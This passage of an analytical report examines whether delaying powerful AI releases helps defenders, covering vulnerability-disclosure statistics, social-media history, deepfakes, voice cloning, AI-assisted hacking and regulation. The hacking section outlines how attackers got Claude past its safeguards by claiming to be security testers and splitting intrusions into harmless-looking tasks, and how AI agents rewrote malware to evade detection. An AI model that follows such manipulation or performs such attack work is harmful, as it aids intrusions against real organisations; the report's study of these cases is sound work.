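|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The last row, calculated by subtraction, nearly tripled. Maintainers released patches for about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650. An average of roughly 3,000 reports were waiting, so maintainers were fixing about 3% of them a month, far below the 15% in the example. At that rate, a four-month head start would leave about 89% of the flaws unpatched.

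The true patch rate is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some of the unpatched reports are false alarms. Many of the reports were also recent. But a flaw counts as patched once a maintainer releases a fix, even if users haven't installed it.

Anthropic had expected many more patches once the 90-day period ended. In May it said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average could only include flaws already patched. Several maintainers told the company they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

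Companies repairing their own programs did better than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies being able to assign paid staff to their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. A head start therefore helps a large software company much more than it helps a project run by two people in their spare time.

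### How many of the flaws were real

By November, six outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic gave priority to findings that looked serious, so the same percentage may not hold for the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed flaws include duplicates and real faults that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the affected part of the program.

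Review was also slow. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws to maintainers after the firms checked them. It sent another 3,225 reports without those checks, often at the maintainers' request, and these may contain more false alarms.

Maintainers sometimes disagreed with the models. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that of the 34 he had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a verdict. These reports came through a newer service that leaves the checking to the maintainer, so they don't contradict the firms' 94.2% figure, but they show how much work a maintainer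 may have to do before fixing anything.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The dashboard showed 629. The dashboard includes every patch Anthropic knew about, while the ledger hides many details until the disclosure period ends, and this may partly explain the difference. Both numbers are small compared with the 5,087 reports.

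Garrity found 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, that he could credit to Anthropic. They made up about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers had used only two of them as far as VulnCheck knew. He took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also be likely to use few of the flaws if maintainers had patched them before the details became public. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often attackers exploited the thousands of flaws that are still secret.

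The ledger lets outsiders check some of Anthropic's claims later. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from the full description. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. Nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw was real or serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also complained that Anthropic had not updated the ledger from May until about the start of September.

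### Whether public models find the same flaws

If public models could already do everything that Mythos Preview did, withholding it delayed nobody. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar claim in June, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. He also criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust the company without the details. His short post doesn't describe a test.

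Anthropic partly agreed, writing that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its business customers had patched their 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale. An attacker could presumably have used public models to look for flaws in the same programs.

Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview finds more flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, but it is not conclusive. Mozilla found over ten times as many with Mythos Preview, but in a different version of Firefox, and its staff may have improved their methods in between. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws. The older model's score is good, but reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one.

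The difference is much larger for exploits, as Anthropic's Firefox test showed. In another Anthropic test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 took control of one. These are Anthropic's own results, but AISI's tests and ExploitBench also showed large differences between models in carrying out attacks.

VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and about 1,670 in November. The increase shows that Anthropic's models kept finding the same flaws, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of its own. It marks a flaw that others already knew about as withdrawn. The increase is therefore little evidence for VulnCheck's argument that other people were finding the flaws first, or for Schneier's position.

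A fair test would give each model the same large programs and the same budget, with no hints about where to look, and have independent reviewers count both the real flaws and the false alarms. Showing a small model the faulty lines and asking what is wrong with them would not be enough, because most of the work is finding those lines among millions of others. The reviewers would need to count false alarms because a model that flagged every line as dangerous would catch every flaw without narrowing the search.

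Schneier's claim is therefore plausible for many ordinary flaws and doubtful for the hardest ones, and it does not cover exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview did not stop attackers from searching for flaws with AI, but it probably slowed down people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could find a flaw with a public model but lacked the skill to turn it into an attack.

### When a delay is worth its cost

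A delay helps defenders most when a few people can make a repair that protects everyone else. This was true when the Microsoft team warned the makers of DNA-screening software, and it is true of a flaw in Firefox. A delay helps much less with cloned voices, because a few extra months bring a repair closer only if someone uses that time to replace voice recognition with another way of checking identity.

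Defenders also have to finish their repairs within the head start. Under the usual disclosure rules, a software maker that finishes its patch just before the 90-day limit has about 45 more days before the details come out, or about four and a half months in all. That is close to the measured lag of open-weight models. A company with enough staff can probably report one batch of flaws, fix them and distribute the patches in that time, but volunteers with a backlog of thousands of flaws cannot.

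Those volunteers would benefit more from extra help than from extra time. At a repair rate of 3% a month, they would need about 21 months to repair as much as they would in four months at 15%. Anthropic wrote that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting patches installed. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The November figures come too soon after that announcement to show whether the money is helping.

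Every month of delay also hurts defenders outside the programme. A small company that makes hospital software may have flaws in its code that no Glasswing partner will ever look for. Once attackers have an equivalent model, further delay handicaps only these defenders. The developer should therefore decide in advance which repairs it is waiting for, publish regular counts of them, and widen access for defenders when the backlog stops shrinking or a comparable open-weight model appears.

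## Whether the industry anticipates misuse

A developer can use a delay to prepare for misuse only if it expects the misuse. Critics of the technology industry think companies rarely do, and instead release products as fast as they can and deal with abuse after it has hurt people. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, written soon after ChatGPT came out, called this a game of "build fast and ask questions later" and compared it with the early rush into social media.

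### Facebook's admissions in 2018

The best-known evidence for the charge comes from Facebook. Chakrabarti (2018), its product manager for civic engagement, wrote in January that the company had been "far too slow" to recognise abuse of its platform in 2016. He called Russian interference around that year's US election a new kind of threat that Facebook could not easily have predicted, but said the company should have done better.

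In April, Zuckerberg (2018) told US senators in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* that Facebook's security team had watched for hacking and malware before the election and had dealt with several such threats linked to Russia. Facebook's staff had expected Russian attacks of this older kind, but they were too slow to spot the network of fake accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation. About 470 accounts and pages published some 80,000 posts over two years, and Facebook estimated that 126 million people may have had at least one of them in their feeds. The estimate doesn't measure how many people read or believed the posts. Facebook closed the accounts in August 2017, nine months after the election.

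The Cambridge Analytica scandal began in 2013, when Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge researcher, released a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people installed it, which gave him some information about tens of millions of their friends. Facebook sharply limited this kind of access in 2014. It learned only in 2015, from journalists, that Kogan had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and it accepted formal assurances that everyone involved had deleted the data. In 2018 journalists reported that the firm might not have deleted it. Facebook had limited access before it knew about the abuse, but had not found out what data people had already taken.

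According to a commentary on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, press reports and direct appeals repeatedly warned Facebook about the risk of violence in Myanmar, and then about the violence itself. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, accepted that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence there. He was responding to an assessment by the non-profit BSR, which Facebook paid but which kept editorial control.

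By November 2018, Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's language. In the third quarter of that year, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the country and found 63% of them itself, up from 13% at the end of 2017. These percentages leave out whatever Facebook missed, but such a fast improvement suggests that the company could have done much of this work earlier.

The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Zuckerberg had made similar statements more than a dozen times. It cited the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called them a "14-year apology tour" and started her list with a privacy dispute in 2006. A company that is surprised this often is probably not trying hard to anticipate problems, though a single surprise would be forgivable in a new industry.

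AI developers knew this history. Axios reported that in 2019 Dario Amodei criticised the designers of Twitter and Facebook for failing to think ahead, adding that "now we're paying the price". Thinking ahead would not have been enough in Myanmar, where Facebook had heard about the danger but did too little.

### Why a company might not wait

A company that releases a product early collects the income, while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose an early release would earn a company $20 million and cause $50 million of harm. If the company expects lawsuits and lost reputation to cost it $5 million, a tenth of the harm, it still gains $15 million by releasing, although society as a whole, including the company, loses $30 million. The company would have a financial reason to wait only if it expected those costs to exceed $20 million, or 40% of the harm.

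Competition makes waiting harder. Imagine two companies that can each spend three months testing a product for misuse:

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Earns $50 million | Earns $20 million |
| Company releases at once | Earns $80 million | Earns $45 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by skipping the tests. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip them and earn $45 million each. Each would have earned $50 million if both had run the tests. A rule requiring both companies to test would increase their earnings and make the public safer.

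The events of 2022 and 2023 fit this pattern fairly well. Google and Meta had been reluctant to release their most advanced systems, partly because of embarrassments such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users easily prompted to repeat racist statements in 2016. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific research, in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days of criticism. OpenAI was smaller and had less to lose, and its success with ChatGPT reportedly led Google to declare a "code red" and ship products faster. Axios also reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which had some guardrails, lost attention to Stable Diffusion, which had far fewer.

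In September 2026 The Irish Times reported similar pressures against slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, and Chinese companies had competitive models. The American companies also feared that agreeing with each other to pause could break competition law. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which a company in the situation described above would be expected to say.

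But incentives don't determine what a company will do. Google and Meta held products back because they feared causing offence and being held liable, so the risk of a scandal can also make companies cautious. And companies under much the same commercial pressure have behaved very differently, as the case of Grok shows.

### The companies' defence

AI companies can reply that they have already learned from social media. Most of the largest have adopted safety frameworks, under which they test models for dangerous abilities before release. Companies have also sometimes withheld a product. In March 2024, for example, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but offered it only to a small group of partners.

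Companies have also added safeguards before they were sure they needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against people seeking help with biological and other weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also look for misuse and publish what they find. OpenAI began its public reports in February 2024 and later said it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams, hacking and covert propaganda. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to create tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

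These reports are good evidence that companies monitor their users, but weaker evidence that they prepare for misuse before a release, because a company can catch misuse it didn't anticipate.

### Five kinds of misuse

Dates can be used to test both the charge and the defence. For each kind of misuse, the table dates a clear early warning, an early serious safeguard and the first well-documented large-scale harm. A safeguard counts as serious here if a developer built or staffed it against that particular misuse. Rules in the terms of use and a model's ordinary refusals don't count.

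| Misuse | Early public warning | Early serious safeguard | Large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written propaganda | February 2018: the report by Brundage and colleagues | February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | Repeated use since 2024, but no good measurement of harm |
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017: press reports of face-swapped pornography | April 2022: DALL-E 2 limits sexual images and real faces | 2019: researchers count thousands of videos online |
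| Voice cloning | February 2018: the same report | 2019: Descript requires the speaker's consent | January 2024: thousands of calls in a fake Joe Biden voice |
| AI-assisted hacking | February 2018: the same report | February 2024: OpenAI starts reporting the networks it disrupts | August 2025: Anthropic discloses large-scale extortion |
| Biological weapons | July 2023: Amodei's testimony to US senators | May 2025: stricter protection on Claude Opus 4 | None documented |

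There may have been earlier warnings in any of these cases, which would make the industry's response slower than it appears. The safeguard column also favors the industry, because it counts a safeguard even if only one developer adopted it. With those caveats, somebody in the industry acted before the large-scale harm in every case except sexual deepfakes, though these actions may not have protected anyone.

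### Propaganda came, but its effect is unclear

OpenAI foresaw machine-written propaganda and withheld the full model when it announced GPT-2. Governments and their supporters later used OpenAI's models for propaganda. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, included at least four case studies of covert influence operations.

One user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports about other operations, from which OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The refusal may have done little to hinder an effort of that scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledged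 that the people behind these campaigns may use different companies' models for different parts of the work.

In June OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, according to its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described users who invented American and Chinese immigrant identities to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks automatically. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

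These cases confirm the 2019 prediction that people would use language models for propaganda, but they don't show how many readers the propaganda persuaded. In an earlier update, OpenAI wrote that people misusing AI were mostly adding it to old methods to work faster. The industry therefore anticipated this misuse well, though it may have overestimated the harm.

### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case for the critics. The public learned of the danger from the abuse itself, when the press reported in December 2017 that an anonymous Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornography made without consent. Websites began to ban such videos in 2018, but hobbyists made much of the early software, and no company could withhold it.

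xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did control its chatbot Grok, and by then it had eight years of warnings. It had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot (2026). On 29 December it gave users of the social network X, which Musk also owned, a tool that could alter photographs of real people. Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children.

Several groups tried to measure the result:

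- Bouchaud (2025), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. In 53% of them, someone wore minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. Its count covered nine days.
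- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the figures: 12,995 images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total.
- Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, as Indicator reported. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute.

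The counts differ partly because the groups counted different things. The *Times* counted only images of women, while Copyleaks tried to identify images made without consent. CCDH had not examined the users' requests or the original photographs and could not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of its 3 million images may therefore show willing adults or invented people.

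CCDH's estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 sampled images. Those imply about 23,000 images in total, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group also used AI to help classify the images, and mistakes in judging age would widen the range, but even 19,000 images would be a very serious failure.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards". According to Newswav, X limited the tool to paying users on 8 or 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people in images on 14 January. At the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok made about 1.4 million sexualised images in the five days between the post and the first limit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate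 Grok app could reportedly still be used to undress real people in images after 14 January.

xAI could argue that nobody had seen such abuse on this scale. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, partly agreed. In The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, he observed that earlier "nudifying" tools had never had this distribution or ease of use. But xAI chose to put the tool inside a large social network, so the scale was easy to predict. Rivals had blocked such requests for years, which makes ignorance an unconvincing excuse.

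### Voice cloning

Voice cloning shows how little one company's caution can achieve. From 2019, the audio company Descript required a speaker's recorded consent before copying their voice. In January 2023, ElevenLabs opened its voice cloning tool to the public without an equally strict check. Within days, people used it to fake recordings of celebrities saying racist things, and ElevenLabs then limited cloning to paying customers.

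A year later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. Two months after the calls, OpenAI announced that it was restricting Voice Engine. The decision kept criminals from using this voice-cloning tool, but they already had others.

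Ordinary fraud is harder to count than the election calls, which are well documented mainly because they were public and officials investigated them. A grandmother who hears a familiar voice asking for money may never learn whether software produced it, and if she doesn't report the call, nobody records it. The election calls may be a small part of the harm.

### Hacking with Claude

Anthropic disclosed its first major cases of AI-assisted hacking in 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published in August, described several abuses of the company's model Claude, including large-scale extortion and the sale of ransomware by a criminal with only basic programming skills. In November, Anthropic described a more automated campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group.

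That group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attack worked in stages:

1. A person chose a target and told Claude that he worked for a legitimate security firm testing its defences.
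2. The group's software divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked harmless without the others.
3. Copies of Claude searched the target's network for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them.
4. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
5. Claude collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.
6. A person approved which data to take.

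Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries.

Anthropic had expected such abilities to grow, but was struck by how quickly attackers were using them at scale. Its safeguards caught the campaign only after sustained activity made it conspicuous. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts and warned victims, and afterwards improved its detection. It had foreseen this kind of misuse but was not ready for attackers who hid their purpose by splitting up the work.

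Publishing the case did not stop others from adopting the method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that every class of attacker it investigated now worked in a similar way. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

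Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 organisations by breaking into a single software supplier. Some also stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. An AI developer that checks its customers' identities would see the victim's name in such a case, not the thief's.

In all the hacking cases, the attackers used Claude models that were on general sale. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its more restricted models. This partly supports restricting the strongest models, but those models existed for only part of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough.

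### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the clearest example of companies acting before large-scale harm. Developers have added safeguards and tested models for years, although nobody has documented a mass attack that depended on AI. Critics can still ask whether the danger justifies the restrictions.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the activities it had disrupted included biological misuse. The claim grew stronger as the press repeated it. The Associated Press wrote, in an article carried by WDBO, that the company had blocked research that "could have led to" biological weapons. The Washington Examiner wrote in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* that scientific researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. The Associated Press's claim is much weaker, because research that could contribute to a weapon may have an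 innocent purpose.

Companies probably prepare more for this danger because they would suffer the consequences too. A pandemic caused with a company's model could destroy the company, whereas a single case of fraud barely harms it. If this incentive drives their preparation, companies should take more care over rare disasters than over frequent, smaller abuses, which roughly matches the five cases.

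### What the companies' reports leave out

Anyone who judges the industry by public cases will underestimate its successes. Failures produce victims, investigations and headlines, but a swindler discouraged by a safeguard may give up, leaving no victim to count.

Companies' reports have the opposite bias, because a company chooses which cases to describe. Anthropic wrote that its 2026 cases were the most notable and novel, not typical ones, and that it can see only how people use Claude. Companies have no record of people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

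The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of safety because it depends on both how many misusers a company has and what share of them it catches. Suppose one company has 1,000 misusers and catches 80% of them, while another has 5,000 and catches 10%. The first reports 800 bans and the second 500, so the first seems to have the bigger problem, even though it missed 200 misusers and the second missed 4,500. A useful report would include an estimate of how many misusers the company missed, for instance one based on an independent review of a random sample of conversations.

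Outsiders usually can't collect such evidence. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for conversations that only Anthropic can read, but victims and governments can confirm some attacks. Researchers sometimes meet resistance. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, wrote that X had blocked his organisation's research into the problem on the platform, which he said went well beyond Grok.

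### Grades for the companies

Two groups have tried to compare companies by the same standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Of the six areas graded, the companies did best on sharing information, where the highest grade was a B+. On current harms, the area closest to everyday misuse, the highest grade was a B- and two companies got an F, according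 to the Future of Life Institute.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Its low grade is consistent with the Grok scandal but did not predict it, because the evidence for the index included events from early 2026.

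The grades are informed opinions. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades private. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, has said the companies are in a "race to the bottom", in a *Los Angeles Times* article carried by Magzter. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the index leaves out that summer's pauses and hacking incidents. Most importantly, the experts assessed policies and practices, not how many people each company's products had harmed.

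The second comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measures how much companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The topics companies disclosed least about included how people used their models and what effects that use had. An outsider would need this information to check whether a company had foreseen misuse.

Part of the fall comes from a change in method. The researchers revised their indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But some companies did become much less open, including Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI attributed the pattern mainly to how much each company prioritised transparency.

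Customers may influence that choice. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points on average as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers can ask difficult questions before they sign a contract. People whose photographs end up on X are not customers, so they have no such leverage.

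A company with a high transparency score isn't necessarily careful, because it could openly describe terrible safeguards. The two indices are more useful for comparing companies than for grading the industry. Both show large differences between companies, which count against any blanket claim that the industry does or doesn't anticipate misuse.

### Whether outsiders should decide

If foresight varies this much, the public's safety depends on the least careful company with a capable product. Some people therefore think companies shouldn't be the ones to decide what to release. The incentive argument supports this view, because a legal duty would also bind a company's rivals, and companies would no longer fear that pausing together would break competition law.

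Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But developers still make the first assessment and usually decide when to release a model, so the Act mainly gives regulators a way to challenge bad decisions.

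European lawmakers, like companies, were slow to act on warnings about sexual deepfakes. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December, according to *The National Law Review*. The ban came almost a year after the Grok scandal and nine years after the first reports about deepfakes.

Illinois has enacted a law that requires audits, but their value depends on what the auditor examines. If the company's rules for Grok's image tool were weak, checking whether it followed them would not have helped much. An auditor who tested the tool before release, using requests that users were likely to make, would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. The auditor would also need the power to delay the release, or at least to publish the findings.

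On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court. According to the institute, four of the six companies had already weakened or dropped voluntary promises to pause. A company could still find the accord hard to abandon if customers and investors came to expect the audits.

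Outside pressure had some effect on Grok. The Decoder reported that X widened its restrictions after authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, though the public outcry may have mattered as much. The pressure came only after the images had appeared, because no outsider had the right to inspect the tool before X released it to users.

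## Warning early or waiting for evidence

OpenAI had almost no evidence when it warned in February 2019 that people might misuse GPT-2, while the authorities that investigated Grok in January 2026 could point to millions of images. An early warning like OpenAI's may prove wrong, but a late one may come after people have been harmed or have come to depend on the technology that causes the harm.

### Two versions of the dilemma

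David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. For example, a town could easily have banned cars in 1900, but few people imagined smog and traffic jams. By 1960 everyone could see the smog, but a ban would have been hard because half the town drove to work.

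An AI model can go from easy to change to hard to change in a day if its developer publishes the weights. A hosted model stays easy to change for longer, although customers who have built a business on it will resist changes.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed through trial and error, in small steps that are easy to reverse. Staged release applies much the same idea. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma. Governments can keep rules flexible enough to follow new evidence, or researchers can try to predict a technology's effects as early as possible. Salesforce tried prediction when its staff imagined malicious uses of CTRL before releasing it.

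*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lead them to adopt ineffective or harmful measures that are hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Collingridge stressed how technologies become entrenched, while Bengio and colleagues put more weight on how AI's abilities change faster than researchers can measure their effects on society.

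The dilemma is much worse for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues considered the evidence on harm from AI-generated media robust, but for dangers that depend on future abilities, they had to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A government that wants to ban sexual deepfakes therefore has little need to wait for more evidence, while one that wants to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic must choose between acting on weaker evidence and waiting.

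### Asking for evidence first

Some people think governments should wait for evidence before making new AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which opposes waiting, collects their statements. The investor Martin Casado called in 2024 for policy based on evidence instead of "existential angst". Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, thought there was too little evidence of discrimination by AI to justify new policy. As his case shows, people demand more evidence about present harms as well as distant catastrophes.

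Waiting for evidence has an obvious advantage, because a restriction is sure to have drawbacks, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. A rule written before there is evidence may also address the wrong danger.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* accepts that evidence is indispensable but objects to using its absence to postpone rules that would make companies more open. Those rules help produce the evidence. Requiring companies to report serious misuse, for example, is a fairly light burden and helps a government decide whether it needs to do more. Banning a whole class of models is a much heavier burden, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence first. Asking for the same evidence before a reporting rule delays a source of that evidence. Bengio and colleagues also noted that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Without a reporting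 rule, a company could withhold data that would settle whether regulation is needed, then oppose regulation for lack of evidence.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule helps to show what people disagree about when a developer considers delaying a release. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *L* is the loss if the danger is real and the developer releases the model at once.
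- *e* is the share of that loss that a delay would avert.
- *C* is the cost of the delay, including whatever honest users miss in the meantime.

The delay is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*. The left side is the average loss the delay prevents, in the same units as *C*. Equivalently, *p* must exceed *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose *C* is 1 and *L* is 20. If the delay would avert the entire loss (*e* = 1), it is worthwhile when the danger is more than 5% likely. If it would avert only a quarter of the loss (*e* = 0.25), the danger has to be more than 20% likely. Two people who both put the danger at 10% can disagree about the delay if one expects defenders to finish their repairs before attackers catch up and the other doesn't.

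The rule also explains why people who fear a catastrophe will act on little evidence. With a loss of 10,000 and *e* still at 0.25, a 0.04% chance is enough to justify acting. *Big bang, low bar* sums up this reasoning in its title. It replied to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "AI doomsday". But nobody can reliably tell a 0.04% chance from a 0.004% one, so the decision would rest on a guess. Anyone could justify any delay by imagining a large enough disaster. Delay can also do great harm, for instance if the withheld model would have helped researchers find a medicine sooner.

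### What the rule leaves out

A developer that raises a false alarm may lose some credibility, *K*. This loss occurs only if the danger is not real, so delay is now worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *L* exceeds *C* + (1 − *p*) × *K*. If *K* is 1 and *e* is 0.25, the chance of real danger needed to justify delay rises from 20% to 33%. But a developer that keeps quiet about a real danger also loses credibility. If that loss is also 1, the chance needed falls to about 29%.

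The rule also leaves out what a developer can learn while waiting. Suppose the danger is 10% likely and a full delay would avert a quarter of the resulting loss. The delay averts a loss of 0.5 on average but causes a loss of 1, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose a short study that causes a loss of 0.2 would show for certain whether the danger is real. Nine times out of ten, the developer releases the model after the study. Otherwise it goes ahead with the full delay, which averts a loss of 5 and causes a further loss of 1. The average gain is 0.4, twice the loss from the study, so a short delay can be worthwhile even when a long one isn't.

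The rule also doesn't help people who disagree about *p*. If it calls for a delay when the chance of danger is at least 20%, someone who puts the chance at 5% will release the model and someone who puts it at 40% will hold it back. One outcome will not show who was right, because even if the chance is 40%, no danger appears 60% of the time.

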